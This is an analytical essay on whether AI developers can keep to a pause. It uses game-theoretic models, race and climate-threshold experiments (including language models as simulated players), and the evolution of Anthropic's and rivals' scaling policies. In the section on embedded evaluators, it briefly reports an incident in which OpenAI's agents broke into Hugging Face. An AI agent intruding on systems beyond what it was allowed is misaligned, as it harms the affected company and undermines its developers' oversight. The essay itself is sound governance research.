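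Scaling laws could provide such a forecast. A rival could use Kaplan and colleagues' curve to estimate, from a model's error, the computing power used to train it. If the rival measured the error to within 1%, its estimate could be accurate to within roughly 20%, provided both developers used equally efficient methods.

Hidden progress can make it hard to tell whether a developer is keeping to a pause. If a developer finds a way to train twice as efficiently, its next model will seem to have used twice the computing power. Others could then wrongly suspect an honest developer of cheating, or believe a dishonest one that falsely credited its progress to better methods. Anyone relying on the older scaling curve, for example, would have overestimated the computing power used to train DeepMind's more efficient Chinchilla. If a pause limited only computing power, this problem would get worse over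 time, because developers could keep improving their methods without breaking the pause.

Rivals also need data to compare. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's release of figures on its models' perplexity over time. Perplexity is another measure of how badly a model predicts text, so regular figures measured on the same text would make this kind of inference easier. They still would not show what a developer had achieved with an undisclosed model.

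### Models that outsiders never see

Cartel members in Green and Porter's model see a new price every period, but an unreleased AI model may leave no public trace. Rivals learned of the unreleased Claude Mythos Preview because Anthropic chose to announce, in April 2026, that the model had found serious flaws in widely used software.

Developers may more often conceal their progress for longer. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 participants gave a clear view on what laboratories would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected laboratories to keep these models internal, and only 20% expected a public release. One participant suggested that a developer might keep its best model to itself and sell smaller models trained to imitate it. The sample is small and these are predictions, but they suggest that a developer's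 public models could become a poor guide to the capabilities it has internally.

But commercial pressure pushes developers to release models, since an unreleased model earns no sales. The interviewees also mentioned leaks and a culture of boasting. OpenAI reported six months of safety work before it released GPT-4. In the first table, rivals could tolerate a six-month lag at α = 2 but not at α = 2.1, so even an ordinary delay like this could determine whether a pause holds.

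Hidden models may damage a pause more than Fudenberg and Koh's extension implies. In the extension, firms gain nothing from a new capability until they deploy it publicly, and their top speed is fixed. But *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that developers can use their most capable internal systems to speed up research on the next ones. A developer that did this during a pause would build a larger lead in the same period of hidden work, so rivals would have to detect the work sooner than the table suggests.

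Outsiders struggle to judge unreleased models even when they know the models exist. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that the capabilities of the most advanced ones may be especially hard to assess. This difficulty also makes it hard to measure the gap between internal and public models at any given time.

A promise to pause when a model becomes dangerous creates a further difficulty, because announcing the danger reveals progress. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that finds evidence of a dangerous capability and can publish it or stay silent. A warning helps others defend themselves, but a competitor may also take it as a sign that the laboratory is ahead. If dangerous findings are a strong enough sign of progress, the competitor sometimes speeds up in response. The most advanced laboratories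 lose most from this, so they stay silent more often.

Rewarding a laboratory for warnings also makes its rival accelerate more often. Up to a point, doubling the laboratory's total benefit from reporting doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one makes the rival accelerate, so the number of accelerations quadruples. A confidential channel to a smaller group of defenders can make the rival less likely to respond to each public warning. In Ding's model, warnings still reduce the overall risk of an accident if reducing that risk is the laboratory's only reason to report.

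There is little evidence that real developers respond this way. Ding notes that OpenAI expanded its own cybersecurity access programme soon after the Mythos announcement, but that public records cannot show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. In a clearer case, from mathematics, OpenAI reported starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

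### Knowing who is ahead

Two older models seem to count against transparency. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team draws a random level of capability and chooses how much of it to give up for safety. The team with the most capability left builds the first powerful AI. The less safety that team chose, the more likely a disaster is.

Suppose there are two teams, capability ranges from 0 to 2, and each team considers losing as bad as a disaster. By the paper's formulas, the risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. Teams that learn they are nearly equal in capability have the most to gain by cutting safety, because a small cut can decide who wins.

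More information can also make this race less dangerous. If capability ranges only from 0 to 1 and losing is half as bad as a disaster, the risk of disaster is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when each also knows the other's.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of winning. Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, and public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In their main example, capability ranges from 0 to 1.44, and public knowledge becomes the riskier of the two at a decisiveness of 6. At that level, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning.

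Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive when states know clearly how research effort turns into success, as they might when a new technology is a larger version of an existing one. Reliable scaling laws provide this kind of knowledge. If they make AI races decisive, predictability raises the danger directly and also makes it riskier for rivals to know each other's position.

The paper supports the argument with the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942, the uncertainty had fallen enough for the United States to accurately forecast how much longer development would take, and its spending on the bomb rose sharply. But the country had also entered the war in December 1941, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from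 better forecasts and how much from greater urgency.

Predictable training error need not make AI races decisive either, since a slightly better model may not win the market.

There is still a case for transparency during a pause, because developers need to know whether a rival has broken its promise and can respond if it has. In both of these models, teams choose their safety level once and have no agreement to enforce, so they can use information only to judge how close the contest is. An inspector could confirm that every developer had stayed below an agreed limit on training without publishing anyone's test scores. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that secrecy can make trust and agreements harder to achieve.

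Secrecy can also lead a country to race against a threat that doesn't exist. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile programme in the late 1950s, hoping the United States would give up. The Americans believed they were behind and built faster. When they learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

### Evaluators inside the companies

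Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers could shorten the detection lag by letting outside evaluators work inside their companies and follow research before deployment. They name METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, as an example. In their model, both firms can benefit from committing to this openness because it sustains pacing where hidden progress would otherwise have ended it.

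In September 2026, leaders of frontier companies promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Anthropic then gave METR's researchers this level of access to internal systems, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access.

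Evaluators need early access because a test of the finished model comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face, since the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was seeking the role of embedded evaluator itself. The reasoning still applies to a pause, because an evaluator who sees a model only just before its release gives rivals hardly any more warning than the release would.

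These evaluators do not yet have the job of checking whether developers keep to a pause. Under Apollo's proposed design, evaluators would check developers' claims about safety, so a developer could pass while training much faster than it had agreed to. To enforce a pause, evaluators would need to monitor the start of training runs, the use of computing power and the progress of internal models, and they would need permission to tell rivals about a breach. Any agreement would also have to cover internal research systems explicitly. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* finds that such systems can already escape legal duties when the boundary between research and deployment is unclear.

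Fast access is not enough if evaluators report their findings slowly. Suppose an evaluator notices a breach after two weeks but publishes only once a quarter, and a rival then needs a month to restart its own training. The developer that broke the pause could have a head start of up to four and a half months. At α = 2.1, that is almost the longest lag the pause could survive. If the evaluator immediately announced only that a developer had exceeded the limit, it would remove most of this delay and reveal much less about the developer's position than a full report would.

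Evaluators only partly solve the problem of trust, because they can't tell a developer whether its rival will keep the pause next year. They also need each developer's permission, so one that planned to race could send them away. But rivals would find out at once, and could treat it as a warning months before the new model appeared.

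## What do people do in experiments on races and uncertain danger?

An evaluator can tell a developer that its rival has broken a pause, but the outcome depends on how the developer reacts. In the models described so far, the developer chooses its best reply, whereas people in laboratory games often do something else. Experiments on races show how people respond to a rival, and experiments on climate change show how much their restraint depends on knowing where the danger starts.

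### A race for a £2 prize

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 340 people played an online race in pairs, each running a company. In every round they chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The company in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

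Unsafe choices also increased the risk that the winner would lose everything they had earned in the race. A winner who had always chosen unsafe development faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. One who had chosen it half the time faced half the maximum, and players who lost the race faced no such risk.

Players chose unsafe development about 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, although the researchers had predicted safer choices at 90%. When the maximum risk was 10%, players chose unsafe development 64% of the time. The gap between 10% and the higher levels was statistically significant, but the researchers added the 10% group only after seeing the first results. Players' attitudes to risk, which the researchers measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict their behaviour.

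The rival's last move had the clearest influence on players' choices. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.3 times higher if the rival had just done so. The effect shrank when the researchers accounted for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. After this adjustment, it fell slightly short of statistical significance for players who had just chosen safely themselves.

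The evidence that falling behind causes recklessness is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safely, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely significant, and was no longer significant when the analysis left out first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen unsafe development, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed.

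If people do copy their rivals' unsafe choices, this could help or harm a pause. The threat of retaliation deters defection in repeated games, but copying can also turn one lapse into a race. The players could not talk or make promises, so the experiment measures how much restraint people show without an agreement, not whether they would keep one.

### When safety would have paid

The paper compares these choices with a benchmark in which each player must always be safe or always be unsafe. The table shows each player's expected points in a race of average length.

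| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Both unsafe | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

A player who races against a safe rival is sure to finish first and earns 121.6 points if it avoids the setback. With a maximum risk of *p*, its expected payoff is 121.6 × (1 − *p*), which is more than the 59 points from staying safe when *p* is below about 0.515. If the rival also races, the expected payoff from racing is 68 × (1 − *p*), which is more than the 5.4 points from staying safe when *p* is below about 0.921. The only equilibrium is therefore for both players to race when *p* is below 0.515 and for both to stay safe when it is above 0.921. Between those values, both outcomes are equilibria.

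The benchmark is a stag hunt at both 60% and 90%, but choosing safety requires much less trust at 90%. At 60%, a player should choose safety only if it thinks its rival is at least 68% likely to do the same. At 90%, a 3% chance is enough, because racing against an unsafe rival earns hardly more than losing to one. Yet people chose unsafe development equally often at both levels, so they do not seem to have been making this calculation.

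Their choices make more sense if players can react to each other. Suppose a player moves unsafely in the first round and then copies a rival that is always safe. The player stays half a step ahead and wins. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, the player's chance of a setback is only 10%, so they expect about 99 points instead of 59. Always being safe is therefore never an equilibrium when players can use such strategies. At a maximum risk of 90%, the only equilibrium among the four strategies the paper considers is to start safely and then copy the rival. Two players who do this stay safe throughout, which supports making a pause conditional on what rivals do.

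But even this richer model predicts almost no unsafe choices at 90%. To match what people did, the researchers had to assume that payoffs only weakly influenced people's choices and that much of the variation was random.

### Language models in the same race

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried using language models as stand-ins. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in the same two-player race. The table compares six of them with people. The last column shows how much the rival's previous move contributed to a statistical prediction of the player's next move.

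| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Weight of the rival's last move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Unclear |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| People | 56% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

GPT-5.4-nano made unsafe choices at nearly the same average rate as people, but its choices depended little on what its rival did. It would be a poor stand-in for people in studies of a pause, which depends on how each side reacts to the other. Claude Sonnet 5 reacted to its rival about as strongly as people did, but made unsafe choices less than half as often.

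Claude Opus 5 almost always raced when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never did at 90%. Its average racing rate of 33% implies that it mostly stayed safe at 60% too. This matches the benchmark for players who trust each other to choose the better equilibrium. Trust may have been easier for the models, since each played against a copy of itself, while people played against strangers.

The models' play was also much less varied than people's. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into 11 common patterns of play. People's races included all 11, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three of them and all of Claude Opus 5's into two. This matters because one reckless company can end a pause, and a simulation that uses the same model for every company could easily leave that company out.

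Telling a model to act as a risk-seeking executive instead of a cautious one raised its share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A researcher could therefore make a simulated pause succeed or fail by changing a sentence in the instructions.

It is also uncertain how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, older model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Stronger models would probably do better, but their choices could count as strategy only if they passed the same test. Models may still be useful for finding faults in an experiment's design before people take part.

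### A disaster at a known point

In the AI race experiment, players knew their own risk exactly, and an unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it. A disaster from AI could hurt everyone, and nobody knows how capable a model must be to cause one. Experiments on climate change are closer to this situation.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had 400 students at the University of Magdeburg play in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing 10 cents each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost €15. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, neither of which was binding.

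When the students knew the threshold was 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided disaster, and groups contributed 150.9 chips on average. Each member's fair share was 15 chips, which cost €6. If the other nine contributed theirs, a student who held back one expensive chip saved 95 cents (€1 minus the lost 5-cent payment) but lost €15. Nobody had a reason to hold back unless they expected others to. This made restraint a coordination problem, like a stag hunt with ten hunters. In a separate theoretical paper, Barrett wrote that in such cases the threat of catastrophe is enough to enforce an agreement to avoid it.

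Cooperation could still fail because of one person. In each of the two groups that failed, a single student contributed far less than promised, and all ten members bore the loss.

In another version, the threshold was equally likely to be any value from 100 to 200 chips. The average group contributed 77.2 chips. Nine of the ten groups were certain to suffer a disaster, and the tenth reduced its risk only to 93%.

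If everyone contributes 20 chips, the group reaches 200 and is safe. A student who holds back one chip saves 95 cents and raises the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which costs that student 15 cents on average. The group loses €2 on average to save the €1 price of the chip. Because each student gains by holding back but all end up worse off if everyone does, the uncertain threshold turns a coordination problem back into a prisoner's dilemma.

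Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be had no such effect. When the threshold was 150 but the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided disaster and contributed an average of 155.5 chips. When both the threshold and the loss were uncertain, the average fell to 79.9 and no group was safe.

### How precisely must people know the danger?

The same reasoning gives an exact limit on how uncertain the threshold can be before cooperation fails. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range *w* chips wide, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by 1/*w*, which is worth €15/*w* to the contributor. This exceeds the 95-cent cost only if *w* is below about 15.8.

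*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this prediction by adding three narrower ranges to two of the earlier versions, again with ten groups of ten students in each.

| Possible thresholds | Average group contribution | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Students who contributed at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
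| 150 only | 150.9 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 117.4 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 112.9 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 77.2 | None | 18% |

Cooperation fell sharply between the 10-chip and 20-chip ranges, where the theory predicted it would. With the 10-chip range (145 to 155), six groups were not certain to avoid disaster, but each still had a 30% to 80% chance of avoiding it. With the 20-chip range, every group was certain to fail.

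The students' promises also became less reliable as the range widened, because they pledged slightly more but contributed much less. In the widest range, they pledged an average of 15.8 chips and contributed 7.7. In a questionnaire, students facing wide ranges said they had used pledges mainly to encourage others to contribute. If AI developers behave similarly when nobody knows where the danger starts, their ambitious promises to pause are weak evidence that they will actually pause.

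People cooperate more when they can see what others do over time. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), 240 people played a ten-round version of the game in groups of six. On average, groups had a 90% chance of avoiding disaster when the threshold was $120 and a 42% chance when the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240. Uncertainty did much less harm than in the one-round game.

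Two other sets of groups began with the wide range and received a warning halfway through that narrowed it. Narrowing the range to between $84 and $156 did not help, and these groups had a 38% chance of avoiding disaster. Narrowing it to between $108 and $132 raised contributions significantly and raised the chance to 61%. With only ten groups in each version, though, the difference from 42% could be due to luck. About $2 more from each person would have made the average group in this version completely safe, but only two of the ten groups contributed enough.

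Tests for dangerous capabilities could warn AI developers, but these results suggest that a test might have to locate the danger quite precisely before it changes anyone's behaviour. That would be a problem for company policies whose thresholds are hard to measure.

Developers may also spend too little on research into the danger they face. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) models people who can pay to learn the threshold, meaning how much the group must contribute to avoid disaster, before deciding whether to contribute. This information helps groups avoid disaster when it is cheap but makes them less successful when it is expensive. Learning the threshold is never worth more to a person than the cost of contributing, however much the group would gain. If buyers share what they learn, groups begin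 to cooperate at lower levels of risk, which is an argument for developers to publish their safety research or fund it jointly.

### Clear gains and unclear danger

An AI developer's position resembles the version in which students did worst, because the developer knows more about whether its next model will sell than about where the danger starts. Each further step brings a likely profit and only a small increase in the chance of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh's firms, by contrast, know exactly where their safety threshold lies.

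The students always knew how much they would save by holding back, so these experiments do not show that the predictability of those savings makes them hold back. A variation on the game suggests that it may not. Suppose an expensive chip is equally likely to cost 50 cents or €1.50, and students learn the price only after choosing. If the threshold is 150, they would still contribute, since even €1.50 is far less than the €15 loss. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, they would still hold back, since even a 50-cent chip costs 45 cents more than it pays back directly and reduces the expected loss by only 15 cents.

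Predictable gains make a pause less stable when a developer can wait for news, because they remove its own reason to delay, as in the investment models. Only fear of disaster or of its rivals' response then holds it back, and uncertainty about where danger begins weakens the fear of disaster. A pause is therefore hardest to sustain when developers can predict the gains but don't know where danger begins. Better knowledge of the danger would probably help more than less certain profits.

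In *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty*, Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2020) had 256 Colombian fishers share a virtual fish stock in groups of four. In some groups, a climate event could make the stock recover much more slowly if it fell below 28 fish. These fishers caught less than those who faced no such event, and cooperation did not break down, even when they knew only that the event's probability was between 10% and 90%. They were unsure whether the danger would materialise, but they always knew the critical level. The result therefore fits Barrett and Dannenberg's finding that people can cooperate without knowing how bad a disaster will be, as long as they know how to avoid it.

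### From students to companies

The researchers set the fishers' average earnings to match a typical day's wage, but most of the other players had little at stake. Players in the AI race could earn at most £5 on top of a £2 fee, and the students in Magdeburg stood to lose €15. A company deciding whether to break a pause would have billions of dollars at stake, months to prepare and staff to work out the consequences.

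If companies calculate more carefully than these players did, they could be either more or less cautious. In the AI race with a 90% maximum risk, people chose unsafe development far more often than was good for them, so a company that calculated the risks might be more cautious. With a threshold between 100 and 200 chips, self-interested students should have contributed nothing, but the average group contributed 77 chips, so a company that answers to shareholders might contribute less.

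The number of players also affects the incentive to defect. A student in a group of ten bore only a tenth of the expected loss from holding back a chip. If three similar developers agreed to pause, each would bear a third of the losses that its own defection imposed on the group, so its private interest would be closer to the group's. Each developer would still ignore the harm to everyone outside the agreement.

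The games were also short. Students in the one-round climate games could not punish a broken pledge, and even the ten-round version ended within a single session. Real developers could build trust over years or retaliate when a rival defects. But they would also face new competitors and changes of leadership, and the point of danger could move while the agreement was in force.

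## What became of developers' promises to pause?

In September 2023 Anthropic publicly promised to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with commitments that depend largely on what its competitors do. Anthropic says it had put the required safeguards in place until then, so it had not had to pause under the old promise. It has published every version of the policy and its reasons for the change, which makes this the best-documented case of a developer loosening a promise to pause.

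### The promise of 2023

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) sorted models into numbered safety levels, based loosely on the US government's rules for handling dangerous germs. A level 2 model showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show some ability to act on its own. Each level had its own rules for protecting a model from theft and for releasing it. Anthropic promised to stop training or delay the release if it could build a more capable model but could not yet follow the rules for that model's level.

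To stop in time, Anthropic had to know when a model was nearing the next level. It planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that counts better training methods as extra computing power. It aimed for the tests to raise the alarm when a model had a sixth of the effective computing power at which it would become dangerous. A model that narrowly avoided the alarm could then grow fourfold before its next test and still be a third below the dangerous level. Anthropic suggested tracking these increases through the model's error at predicting text, so the scaling laws that help developers forecast their returns were also part of its plan for stopping.

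But the plan depended on predicting a model's danger as reliably as its error, which Anthropic could not do. In October 2024 it dropped the fixed sixfold buffer, explaining in its version history that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions". The company also admitted some small failures to follow its own rules, such as finishing a round of tests three days late, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

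Anthropic's 2023 policy addressed rivals in two passages. In a footnote, the company rejected the argument that it was acceptable for its models to be dangerous if other companies' models were. Elsewhere, it said it could imagine a "substantial loosening" of the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would loosen them only in consultation with governments and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

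### From rogue states to ordinary rivals

The exception became much wider in October 2024. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), a comparison of the old and new texts, quotes a new footnote about what Anthropic could do if any other frontier developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to. If this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", reasoning that its own models would then add little to the total danger. If it lowered them, it would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. The footnote was still in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025).

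The 2025 version also kept a definite promise to pause. If a model needed level 3 security that Anthropic could not yet provide, the company would stop training any other model that became equally capable. It could protect the first model with temporary safeguards. If those were not good enough, it would withdraw that model from customers or delete it, though it expected to do so rarely.

Anthropic first applied the level 3 safeguards in May 2025. In the same month, it narrowed the security standard to no longer require protecting models against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of people misusing a model, not from a few employees stealing it. That may well be right, but the change also made the company's own standard easier to meet.

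Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The strictest safeguards are now recommendations, and Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

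| Version | When Anthropic would pause | If rivals take fewer precautions |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Whenever it cannot provide the safeguards its model requires | No loosening, except in an extreme emergency |
| October 2024 to May 2025 | The same, but temporary safeguards may replace a pause | Anthropic may lower the required safeguards |
| February 2026 onwards | In two situations that depend on its competitors | Anthropic does not promise to pause |

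Anthropic still promises, whatever its rivals do, to keep or improve its level 3 protections against chemical and biological weapons and to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also publishes safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. Any company is free to pause, so rivals cannot infer from this what Anthropic will do.

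### Three situations involving competitors

An appendix to version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) lists the company's commitments related to competitors. Two of the three apply only to "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

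| Situation | Evidence needed | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make the same argument | To match or exceed their precautions, delaying until it can |
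| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

When Anthropic is ahead, its promise resembles the leading firm's strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model. In that model, slowing down first benefited the leader only if the rival would also slow down after catching up. This first commitment gives a rival no reason to do so, because Anthropic's obligation ends once it loses its lead.

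The second commitment applies only if every relevant competitor is careful. If four of five rivals had excellent safeguards and the fifth did not, it would not oblige Anthropic to delay. The third commitment applies if even one competitor is careful, but it covers only safeguards that Anthropic could copy with little burden, which excludes a pause.

Anthropic therefore does not promise to delay when several developers are close to a highly capable model and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic expected this situation when it rewrote the policy, and it is also the situation in which a pause is hardest to sustain in the models from earlier sections. The company says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover.

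Anthropic has made it somewhat more awkward for itself to continue development in a race with other companies. If it justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its risk report must be approved by both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees its public mission. The report must also compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. The company can still continue if the board and the trust agree.

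### Matching down and matching up

The old policy began with strong safeguards that could fall if rivals lagged, while the new one begins with weaker safeguards that rise if rivals do better. Two firms can keep their promises under these rules and still have very different levels of safeguards.

Suppose two firms each choose strong or weak safeguards in every round. They get 6 each if both choose strong and 3 each if both choose weak. If they differ, the firm with weak safeguards gets 5 and the other gets 1. This is the stag hunt from the first section. A firm that matches down starts with strong safeguards, while one that matches up starts with weak ones. After the first round, both kinds of firm copy their rival's last choice.

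| Policies | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both match down | Strong, strong | Strong, strong | Strong, strong |
| Both match up | Weak, weak | Weak, weak | Weak, weak |
| First matches down, second matches up | Strong, weak | Weak, strong | Strong, weak |

When both firms promise to match stronger safeguards, each gets 3 a round forever, although both would prefer 6. Neither breaks its promise, because neither ever sees stronger safeguards to match. In the mixed case, the firms keep switching between strong and weak safeguards, always opposite to each other, and average 3 a round. If the first firm waited one more round before weakening its safeguards, the second would catch up and both would keep strong safeguards.

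Two firms that match each other's safeguards can still move from weak safeguards to strong ones if one of them goes first. Suppose one firm strengthens its safeguards for one round and keeps them strong only if its rival agrees to follow. It loses 2 in that round and gains 3 in every later round if the rival follows. With a discount factor of 0.6, those gains are worth 4.5, so going first is worthwhile if the firm thinks its rival is more than 44% likely to follow.

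A published promise to match up can help by making that response more likely. It helps less when every competitor has to follow, as in Anthropic's second commitment. If four rivals are each independently 80% likely to follow, the chance that all of them do is only 41%, and moving first is no longer worthwhile at the same stakes.

The example exaggerates the difference between the two policies. Anthropic keeps its existing protections rather than starting from nothing, and the old policy allowed it to lower its safeguards but did not require it to. Anthropic also uses more than written promises to get rivals to follow. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies become much more interested in a practice after a few such conversations. This could spread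 safeguards that rivals can copy without losing much business, but a rival would need a far stronger reason to copy a pause.

### Rivals in other companies' policies

By the spring of 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also allowed for the possibility that competitors would be less careful. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company lower its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

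This last condition stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but it does not set a fixed minimum. If the least careful company kept weakening its safeguards, OpenAI could weaken its own too, as long as they stayed slightly stronger and OpenAI judged that this added little to the total risk.

Google DeepMind kept more discretion. In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, it described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It did not say how far it would loosen them in that case or whether it would announce the change. Anthropic's 2026 policy is similar, although its appendix is more specific about when the company would delay.

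### What the law requires

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by an AI governance research centre, calls these voluntary policies a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Announcing the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) says governments in all three places have started to require frontier developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks.

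California's law also requires large developers to follow the framework they publish and to justify any material change within 30 days. A developer that promised in its framework to pause could face a penalty for breaking that promise. But it could lawfully remove the promise first if it published its reasons.

The EU's code of practice comes closer to requiring a pause. A company that signs it agrees to keep developing a model only if it judges the model's systemic risks acceptable. But signing is voluntary, and each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Anthropic responds to these laws in separate documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework, and still describes its scaling policy as voluntary. The laws therefore make some of the reporting compulsory but leave Anthropic free to rewrite its promises about competitors.

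### Did Anthropic break its promise?

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) argues that Anthropic broke promises when it rewrote the policy. PC Gamer made a similar charge in its headline, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* (2026).

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, anticipated this reaction. On the day of the rewrite, he wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that the company could always revise the policy, and that the text had warned from the start that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones. But he conceded that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast".

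The documents support him for the versions from October 2024 onwards, which contained the footnote about lagging rivals, but much less for the first version. That version allowed an exception if a clearly bad actor was on the verge of causing a global catastrophe, and it ruled out other companies' dangerous models as an excuse. Anthropic reserved the right to update the policy in 2023, but it expected most updates to be "incremental", whereas it describes version 3.0 as a "comprehensive rewrite".

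Some critics had questioned whether Anthropic ever firmly promised to pause. In a review posted under *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, the 2023 announcement, one reader argued that the policy had never strictly required a pause and that Anthropic's presentation of it was misleading. The reader did not expect the company, in practice, to pause for as long as it took to put sufficient safeguards in place. On this view, Anthropic broke no firm commitment in 2026 because it had never made one, but it had let people believe that it had.

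Commenters on Karnofsky's post had the same disagreement about an earlier essay on such commitments. The essay said that developers would delay if they needed time to put safeguards in place. One commenter thought it would be odd to read this as a promise to delay only if others did too, but also noted the essay's warning that voluntary commitments might be too hard to enforce on everyone.

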